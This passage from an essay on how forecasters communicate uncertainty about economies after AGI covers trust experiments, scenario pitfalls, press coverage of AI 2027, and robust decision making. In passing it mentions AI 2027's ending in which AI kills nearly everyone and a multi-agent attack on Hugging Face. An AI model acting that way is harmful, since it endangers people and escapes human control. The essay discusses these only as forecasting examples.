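The Bank promised to act on all twelve recommendations. In late 2024 it described three cases for how persistent inflation might be. Its May 2025 report included two scenarios alongside the main forecast, one with weaker demand and lower inflation, the other with weaker supply and more persistent inflation. In November 2025 it began publishing each committee member's explanation of their vote, so readers can now see where the members disagree.

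Unlike a fan chart, a scenario can explain why a forecast might fail. But readers given two scenarios without probabilities don't know whether to prepare for one more than the other, and the Bank's writers can only choose scenarios they have thought of. In November 2021 they would have had to think of one with a war and a gas shortage. For ordinary forecasts, it seems best to publish both a range and scenarios. After AGI the scenarios matter more, because the past errors that help set a fan's width come from before the structural break.

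### Whether admitting ignorance costs trust

Officials often worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit how little they know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as the number of unemployed people. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

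This is reassuring for anyone publishing a range, but less so for someone who has to admit that a model may lack something important, because she can usually describe that gap only in words. These experiments also used facts about the present, for which statisticians can calculate a margin of error.

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues showed more than 1,000 Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Those who saw a best case and a worst case next to the prediction trusted the scientists more than those who saw the prediction alone. When the text also said that nobody could quantify the full effects, because storm surges are unpredictable, this gain disappeared, but trust was no lower than among those who saw the prediction alone.

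Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied how people respond to labels for the quality of evidence, which is something like confidence in a model. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents Covid-19, with or without such a label. People who saw the label "low" trusted the information less than people who saw no label. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen person from the group without a label would be more trusting than one from the "low" group about 57 percent of the time. People without a label had apparently assumed that the evidence was better than it was, so some of the trust that the label removed was unwarranted.

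Hiding uncertainty can do harm later, when a forecast changes. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran experiments on Covid-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down uncertainty could raise support at first, but that a later reversal in the projections could weaken this effect or even reduce trust in science.

The objection is partly right. A vague admission of uncertainty lowers trust slightly, especially in the short run, while a numerical range barely lowers it. But people in these surveys read a short text and answered questions straight away, so the results can't show what happens to an institution's reputation over ten years of forecasts. The finding about reversals is the most relevant to anyone modelling an economy after AGI, because she will revise her results many times.

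### Manski against "incredible certitude"

*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), by the economist Charles Manski, gives a different reason to admit ignorance. It argues that analysts routinely make exact predictions that their evidence can't support. One example is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, in March 2010, that President Obama's health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The reform would change how insurers, employers and patients behaved, so the true effect could have been very different, but the press reported the single figure. Manski also tells a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly dismissed an economist's estimate because it was a range.

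Manski wants analysts to begin with what the data show under weak assumptions and then add stronger assumptions openly. Suppose 100 people take a training course. A year later 50 have jobs, 30 do not, and the researchers cannot reach the other 20. With no assumption about those 20, the share with jobs is between 50 and 70 percent. If they resemble the people the researchers could reach, it is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. Readers who see only the 62.5 percent cannot tell that it depends on this assumption, which they might well reject, since people who have found work may be harder to reach.

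He also describes how two experts can make strong but incompatible assumptions and publish exact, contradictory answers. Readers can't tell whether the experts disagree about the evidence or the assumptions, so many choose the expert they like. The long dispute about growth after AGI is partly like this. If both sides first published the range of answers that follows from what they agree on, outsiders could see which assumption separates them.

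### Why a detailed story sounds more likely

Readers of scenarios are prone to another error, the conjunction effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People often judge that two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, though this can't be true.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even to professional forecasters. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 analysts to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent, and the second group's was 0.47 percent. The second event is a special case of the first,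 so it can't be more likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

People make this mistake less often when they count cases. In another experiment in the same article, the share of respondents who made it fell from about two thirds to about a quarter when the question asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. The sentence "In 20 of 100 runs, wages fall, and in 3 of those 20 the government also falls" is therefore less likely to mislead readers than a page about how the government fell.

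Scenario writers also face a trade-off between detail and plausibility. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan that his team wanted their story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, although Lifland thought that goal was only about 10 or 20 percent likely.

He also pointed out that a story can be too cautious. Suppose that each month has a 3 percent chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include one. Over two years, however, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52 percent, so her story of 24 ordinary months is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. But any particular extraordinary event she added would almost certainly be wrong. Readers need to know which parts of the story she believes and which she added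 because the story needed some event.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* told readers how uncertain its date was, but most people saw the title first. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo began drafting it in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still the mode, the single year they thought most likely. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it would also have been "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

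A forecast's mode and median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47 percent over later years. Her median is 2030. Her most likely year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

In the first footnote of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that their medians were somewhat later than the scenario, which showed something like their mode. The main text warned that the scenario depicted "one of many possible futures" and called predicting superhuman AI an impossible task, but it also described the scenario as the authors' best guess and their goal as predictive accuracy. They added a note about the mode and the medians to the opening only on 22 November 2025, more than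 seven months after publication.

In December 2025 the group published its new model, and in January several newspapers and magazines reported that the apocalypse had been postponed. *Inc.* magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) stated that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of the two endings, in 2030. The scenario was published in April 2025, which may explain the mistake.

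The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It described 2027 as the most likely year, called extinction one possible outcome, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. It still put "doom timeline" in the headline and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

That date came from the new model's website, which by default showed the output for Lifland's median parameters. Several articles attributed the date to Kokotajlo. They also compared it with the mode from the old scenario, which made the change look much larger than it was.

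| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median date for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median date for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 |
| Dates that the press compared | 2027 | 2034 |

If the 2025 medians fell in the middle of the year, Kokotajlo's moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, while the press reported a shift of seven years. The most likely year hardly moved, and Lifland told Filan that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. Kokotajlo's median had been roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, so the reported "delay" reversed only a small part of a much larger shift toward earlier dates.

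The authors answered in late January with AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected that the articles had made them sound confident of 2027, compared a mode with other statistics, and confused two people's forecasts. They conceded that the comparison was an easy mistake because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters by default. In the comments on a copy of the piece, one author wrote that the group had contacted each publication and that only one had replied, denying that its article contained any error.

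The group moved its forecasts earlier again from April onwards, so the headlines were soon out of date and anyone who had read the January coverage as a retraction was misinformed. thezvi had worried that some people were making the opposite mistake and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when it was only a possibility.

*Inc.* got the date of the apocalypse wrong, and no caveat could have prevented that. The confusion between mode and median was easier to foresee, because the year was in the title and the explanation was in a footnote. A subtitle such as "our most likely year, though we expect it to take longer" would have been easy to add. Lifland told Filan that the title had made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. He didn't think this was all bad, since many readers had learned that AGI could come soon.

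### The case for a vivid story

*AI 2027* deliberately tells a specific story, and its team has good arguments for this approach. Claims about the future are often too vague to disagree with, but readers of a scenario can object to a particular step. Writing out a whole sequence of events also made the team notice questions and connections they had missed. Lifland added that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end, which matters because caveats can't inform people who never open the report.

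The results partly support them. The scenario got attention near the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. Because the predictions were concrete, Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade them a year later, which they couldn't have done with a statement that AI might advance quickly. But Lifland was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, and he found the alternatives people submitted less exciting than he had hoped.

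The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the scenario to a Netflix thriller and called it science fiction, as The Independent reported. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen. That is a fair answer about his aims, but readers still encounter characters, dates and a plot, so they are subject to the conjunction effect whatever he intended.

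These arguments show that vivid stories get attention and expose weak steps, but not that readers come away with an accurate idea of how likely the story is. To test that, researchers could give half of a group the scenario and the other half a table with the same forecast, then ask everyone how likely the authors thought AGI was by the end of 2027. Until someone does this, modellers can keep the story and print the probability at the top.

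Writing more than one story also helps. Lifland said the team had two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. This works only if later accounts include both endings, and the one in *Inc.* included only one.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a think tank publishes this sentence about an imaginary country:

> Our scenario shows that government by AI-assisted citizens' assemblies will end poverty by 2041, lifting 4.82 million people above the poverty line.

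In the model, the country has 5 million poor people, each $6,000 a year below the poverty line. The assemblies pay everyone below the line $6,000 a year and fund it with a tax on capital. In a pilot, 482 of 500 volunteers (96.4 percent) claimed the money, and the same share of 5 million is 4.82 million.

The decimals come from a real count, but the people counted were volunteers, who had already shown that they would fill in a form. If the modellers think that between 60 and 95 percent of eligible people would claim a national payment, the result is between 3 million and 4.75 million, and the published figure is above that range. Even if the published figure were right, 180,000 people would still be in poverty, which contradicts the word "end" in the same sentence.

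"Our scenario shows that … will" is a more serious fault, because "will" turns a scenario into a forecast. The Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* has the same problem. All five of its scenarios involved significant change. That may be a good reason to expect change, but it can't show that a future without it is impossible, because the scenarios' authors chose what went into each one.

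The sentence also has no caveats, although the full report might contain twenty pages of them. The assumption most likely to overturn the result is how much the tax raises. Everyone in the model is exactly $6,000 below the line, so if the tax raised slightly too little and the government cut the payment to $5,900, all 5 million people would remain below it. They would still be much better off, but the headline number would be zero.

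A better version takes a paragraph:

> If citizens' assemblies make the country's laws and choose a guaranteed income at the poverty line, and a tax on capital covers the cost every year, 3 to 4.75 million of the country's 5 million poor people would rise above the line by 2041. The range reflects only our uncertainty about how many people would claim the money. The evidence that assemblies could govern a whole country is theoretical, since none has done so. Our weakest assumption is that the state can collect the tax. We left out rising rents and capital moving abroad, both of which would probably make the result worse. We put the chance that the model is adequate for this question below 50%, and we give no probability that any country will adopt the system. We would withdraw the result if a country with a similar tax raised less revenue than it needed two years in a row. We would narrow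 the range if a trial with a random sample of eligible people showed how many claim the money.

A critic can dispute each "if" separately. The successful payment pilot doesn't raise the evidence grade, because the grade is that of the weakest part. The last two sentences commit the writers in advance, which makes it harder for them to explain away bad news later.

Few newspapers will print a paragraph that long, so the think tank should also write its own short version: "Citizens' assemblies could lift 3 to 4.75 million people out of poverty if they adopt a guaranteed income and can pay for it, but no country has tried this." It can test the sentence by asking someone who hasn't read the report what the report predicts. If that person gives a certain outcome, such as poverty ending in 2041, the think tank should rewrite the sentence.

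## Choosing a policy when the model is known to be incomplete

Officials still have to choose a policy when modellers tell them that a model may be missing something important. The usual approach is to agree on a best estimate of the future and pick the policy that does best in it. In slides published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, breaks this into three questions: what future conditions will be, what the best near-term decision is, and how sensitive that decision is to those conditions. He thinks the approach works well when uncertainty is limited. A supermarket can order next week's milk this way. But under deep uncertainty, where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities, they may never settle the first question.

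Other methods start from the decision, and the DMDU Society's *DMDU 2018 Annual Meeting Booklet* (2019) lists five. In robust decision making, planners look for a policy that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures. Info-gap decision theory measures how wrong the best estimate could be before a policy fails. Engineering options analysis puts a price on flexibility, such as foundations strong enough to carry extra floors later. In dynamic adaptive planning and dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners work out in advance when to change course. In an example from the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit, a place will eventually have to change how it uses its land, but installing pumps can delay that change.

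### Robust decision making, step by step

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making in the 1990s and 2000s. It has four steps:

1. Propose a policy and agree on what would count as failure.
2. Run the policy through a model thousands of times under different assumptions.
3. Search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, or decide that the protection isn't worth its cost.

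RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes these steps as a loop that continues until the decision makers settle on a robust strategy.

Suppose analysts test a new unemployment fund under 1,000 sets of assumptions, and it runs out of money in 200 of them. Using a computer, they find that in 150 of these failures, AI took over more than 30 percent of office tasks and tax revenue fell by more than 10 percent. Of the 1,000 runs, 180 met both conditions. The two conditions therefore account for 75 percent of the failures, and the fund fails 83 percent of the time when both are present. Officials can use this short description of what would break the fund to redesign it.

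The analysts chose the assumptions to cover a wide range, not to reflect how likely each one is, so the 200 failures do not mean that the fund has a 20 percent chance of failing.

Lempert argues that scenarios chosen by experts in advance can be biased or unconnected to the decision, so he wants the analysis to produce them. This removes one source of bias, but the analysis still can't find a failure whose cause, such as a banking crisis, is missing from the model.

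### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010, seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, began a study of whether the river could meet the region's needs until 2060. RAND helped them use robust decision making.

The team built 23,508 futures by combining past flows, flows reconstructed from ancient climate records, and climate projections with six scenarios for demand and two for reservoir operation. One test of failure was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, the lake risked falling that low if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic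 metres.) The historical record already included such conditions, so even a manager who distrusted every climate projection had a reason to prepare for them.

The team then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. In the simulations, managers checked two reservoirs and the last five years of flow, and started the next measure on their list only when these fell below set levels. In futures where the river's supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmentally focused measures cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less.

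In a 2015 follow-up, Evan Bloom compared several settings for when to start new measures. Starting earlier led to fewer shortages but could cost more, and no setting was best in every future. In some futures, none of the packages was enough. Bloom found that if managers thought a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent likely, they would probably need larger changes, such as new water markets.

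The states went ahead with some of the measures they were least likely to regret. Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet in 2022, its lowest level since it first filled. The study was right to take such a decline seriously, but nobody knows how low the lake would have been without the study.

### A threshold in place of a probability

Bloom's 30 percent is a threshold, so managers need to know only which side of it they are on.

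Take a small invented case. A government can leave AI companies alone (policy A) or create an agency with the power to slow the use of AI (policy B). In an ordinary future, A scores 10 for people's welfare and B scores 8, because the agency delays some useful products. In an extreme future, where AI displaces most workers within a few years, A scores −20 and B scores 2. If *p* is the probability of the extreme future, the average scores are:

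- A: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*
- B: 8(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 8 − 6*p*

The two policies are equal when 24*p* = 2, or when *p* is about 8.3 percent. Above that, B is better. An economist who gives the extreme future a 15 percent chance and one who gives it a 70 percent chance can therefore both support B.

They also have to agree on the scores, which may be harder. If B scored 5 instead of 8 in ordinary times because the agency did more damage, the threshold would rise to 18.5 percent and the first economist would switch to A.

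### A future that nobody listed

Now suppose there is a third possibility, which the officials did not consider. An authoritarian government takes over the agency and uses its control of AI against opponents. In this future A scores 0 and B scores −30. Keep the extreme future at 20 percent, and take the probability of the new one, *q*, from the ordinary future:

- A: 10(0.8 − *q*) − 20 × 0.2 + 0 × *q* = 4 − 10*q*
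- B: 8(0.8 − *q*) + 2 × 0.2 − 30*q* = 6.8 − 38*q*

These are equal when *q* is 10 percent. If the unlisted future is more than 10 percent likely, A is better, even though the probability of the extreme future is well above its original threshold of 8.3 percent.

Some analysts avoid probabilities and compare regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future. They choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

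| Future | Score of A | Score of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Extreme | −20 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Unlisted | 0 | −30 | 0 | 30 |

With only the first two futures, B's largest regret is 2 and A's is 22, so the officials choose B. Adding the third raises B's largest regret to 30, so they switch to A, even though nobody has assigned a probability to any of the futures.

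A policy is robust only against the futures it has been tested on. Adding a catch-all scenario doesn't solve this, because analysts can't score policies against a future that no one has described. An analyst who calls a policy robust should publish the list of tested futures, so that critics can look for a future in which the policy fails.

Once a critic finds such a future, the officials can revise the policy, as in the fourth step of robust decision making. They might make the agency expire after five years unless parliament renews it. If this raises the agency's score in the authoritarian future from −30 to −8 but lowers it in the extreme future from 2 to 0, the revised policy averages 6.4 − 16*q*. It then beats A as long as the authoritarian future is less than 40 percent likely. The expiry date makes the choice much less sensitive to the unknown probability of that future.

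### Reasoning backward from an outcome

Alex Imas, the economist who doubts individual forecasts, told Patel that economists can work backwards from an outcome, such as a labour share that is zero or unchanged, and ask what could explain it. Each explanation depends on something being scarce, which shows researchers what data to collect.

Suppose that after AGI, businesses selling services performed by people pay 80 percent of their revenue to workers, while automated businesses pay 5 percent. If these services make up a share *s* of all spending, workers receive 0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) of income. For workers to receive 60 percent of income, *s* would have to be about 73 percent. For them to receive 10 percent, *s* would be only about 7 percent.

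The question about the future of work has narrowed to how much people will spend on each other's services. Researchers can start studying this now, for example by checking whether customers keep choosing human waiters as their incomes rise and machines improve. Imas thinks economists need a "Manhattan Project for data" to answer such questions.

Backward reasoning is limited because one outcome can have many causes. The labour share could also stay at 60 percent because governments banned automation in many jobs, or because statisticians counted payments to the owners of AI agents as wages. An economist who considered only human services would collect the wrong data in both cases. The method also doesn't show how likely an outcome is. To estimate that, Imas prefers prediction markets, which combine many people's bets, to individual economists' forecasts.

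### RAND's case for triggers

Data are useful to a government only if it has decided which findings would change its policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasts for RAND and recommended tying plans to observable triggers. They compared AGI to a military crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They disclosed that language models wrote most of the draft, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.

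They give two examples of triggers: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. They also want to base different policies on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI can do in tests, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can depend on job losses and falling wages, while support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

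Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy.

That history can also support automatic responses, since it shows how easily governments ignore a trigger that only starts a discussion. The United States already automatically extends unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes certain levels. This works because the extra payments are easy to stop if the trigger was a mistake. A review seems safer than an automatic ban on a technology, because a ban could drive researchers abroad.

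### What the triggers would miss

| Trigger | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| AI completes software projects of several weeks alone | Harm from many agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face |
| AI automates more than half of AI research | Anything companies do not report |
| AI shows a dangerous capability in a test | Capabilities that nobody tests for |
| Unemployment reaches 10 percent, as in Anthropic's proposals | Falling pay, and job losses in small groups |
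| Employment falls in occupations exposed to AI | Occupations that the chosen measure of exposure leaves out |

The research trigger would probably come early, before most of the acceleration. Automating half of the work would at most double the speed of research, because the steps that people still do would hold it back. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that progress may need more and more automation just to keep its current pace. AI companies have the best data, and they have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. If passing 50 percent led to new restrictions, they would also have a reason to understate it.

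A national unemployment figure can hide large changes in a small group. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a dashboard that tracks 4.6 million US workers. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment was falling by more than 4 percent a year, while the labour market as a whole looked calm. If such workers made up 2 percent of all employees, a 4 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only 0.08 percent.

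A trigger for exposed occupations would catch this, but economists disagree about which occupations are exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures, some based on what workers use AI for and others on what AI could do in theory. According to Lichtenberg, the measures differed most on jobs people often consider at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. A government could therefore delay its own trigger by picking a convenient measure, so it should choose one before the data come in.

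### How early a trigger has to come

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a new system of payments and wants it ready by the time AI has displaced 8 percent of workers. If the share of displaced workers doubles every two years, the government can start when it reaches 4 percent. If the share doubles every six months, it will double four times in two years, so the government has to start at 8 / 2^4 = 0.5 percent. The labour market often fluctuates by that much ordinarily, so a trigger at that level would produce many false alarms.

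One way to shorten the delay is to build the system first and use the trigger only to start payments. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, all of which take years to legislate and set up. They acknowledge that many of the preparations they propose would not be ready if AGI arrived within a few years.

In the earlier case, with only the ordinary and extreme futures, the government could also wait. Under this third policy, C, it starts with A and creates the agency only when a trigger is met. Monitoring lowers the score by half a point, so C scores 9.5 in the ordinary future. In the extreme future, it scores 1 if the trigger is met in time and −20 if it is met too late. If the extreme future is 20 percent likely and *t* is the chance that the trigger is met in time, C averages 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × (*t*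 − 20(1 − *t*)) = 3.6 + 4.2*t*. B averages 6.8, so waiting is better only if *t* is above 76 percent.

### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, many economists said publicly that governments should not wait. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a short statement, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July. The first signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number of signatories was approaching 2,000.

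The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks could include large-scale job losses, and the benefits could include higher living standards. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start working now to understand the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it to complement people and benefit society.

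The signatories include Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. They also disagree about AI. Daron Acemoglu has predicted small productivity gains, and Brynjolfsson has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Acemoglu nevertheless considers it likely that AI will displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. The profession is just as divided. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* survey from a month earlier in which eight of 16 leading economists expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

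People who assign very different probabilities to a huge change could still agree that it is possible, that economists understand it poorly, and that institutions take time to build. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog (Lichtenberg credits the remark to Korinek). Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years, so anyone who waits for certainty will be too late.

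But the signatories did not have to agree on any policy, because the statement names none. Axios attributes the broad support to the statement's tight and vague wording. Two economists on the same side of a threshold can act together only if they are comparing the same policies, but "guardrails" could mean anything from better statistics to a licence for every new AI model.

### The case for waiting

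The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign for this reason. In *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, he worried that the organisers would later publish specific proposals and that people would assume he supported them. He also thinks nobody can steer AI towards complementing workers, because inventors rarely know how people will use their inventions. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Smith pointed out that US employment rates for people in their early twenties and for those aged 25 to 54 were about the same as before ChatGPT, so doing nothing about AI and jobs might be right. (He does want action on AI's security risks.)

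Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for fifteen years, didn't sign either. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objected to building institutions for effects that nobody yet knows. He rewrote the statement as a call for the ability to respond quickly and effectively. One reader replied that institutions may not catch up with a system that moves faster than they can legislate.

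McAfee's version is close to RAND's advice to build the payment system before anyone needs it. The two sides may agree on more than it seems from their argument over signing. Both could support better data and faster benefit systems, and leave the dispute about steering for later.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, would wait for more evidence. He said on a Cato Institute podcast that governments can react to problems in real time, as they did with aircraft safety. Like many who want to act now, he worries about unknown unknowns, which he considers a bigger risk than job losses. But he also sees danger in precaution. He says vague fears held back nuclear power for a generation, which worsened climate change and made electricity expensive.

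His examples show that people can invoke precaution either to slow AI down, for fear of an unforeseen disaster, or to leave it alone, for fear of unforeseen harm from regulators. Sarma and colleagues add that the losses from too much caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

Precautions such as reserves and reversible choices cost money even if nothing goes wrong. A benefit system on standby needs staff, software and regular tests. A company that rents its computers so it can stop at any time usually pays more than one that buys them.

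Whether Cochrane is right to wait depends mostly on how fast AI changes the economy. Reacting worked for the ozone layer because the damage from coolant gases built up over decades. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the gases two years later. The ozone layer is now recovering, though recovery over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s. But if AI displaced most office workers in three years, the same two-year delay would cover most of the transition.

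### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is little evidence that scenario planning works. Supporters often mention the oil company Shell, whose planners described a possible oil shortage before the crisis of 1973. But this is one success, and companies whose scenarios were useless have less reason to talk about them.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), by Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. They used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This is direct evidence that scenarios change choices, but it doesn't show that the choices were better, because someone who pays too much attention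 to the worst case will give up benefits in more likely ones.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to imagine in detail how various political futures might come about and then judge how likely each one was. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The exercise did the most damage to the judgments of experts who were open to many different ideas, who had been the better forecasters. This is another reason to have one group of people write the scenarios and another judge their probabilities.
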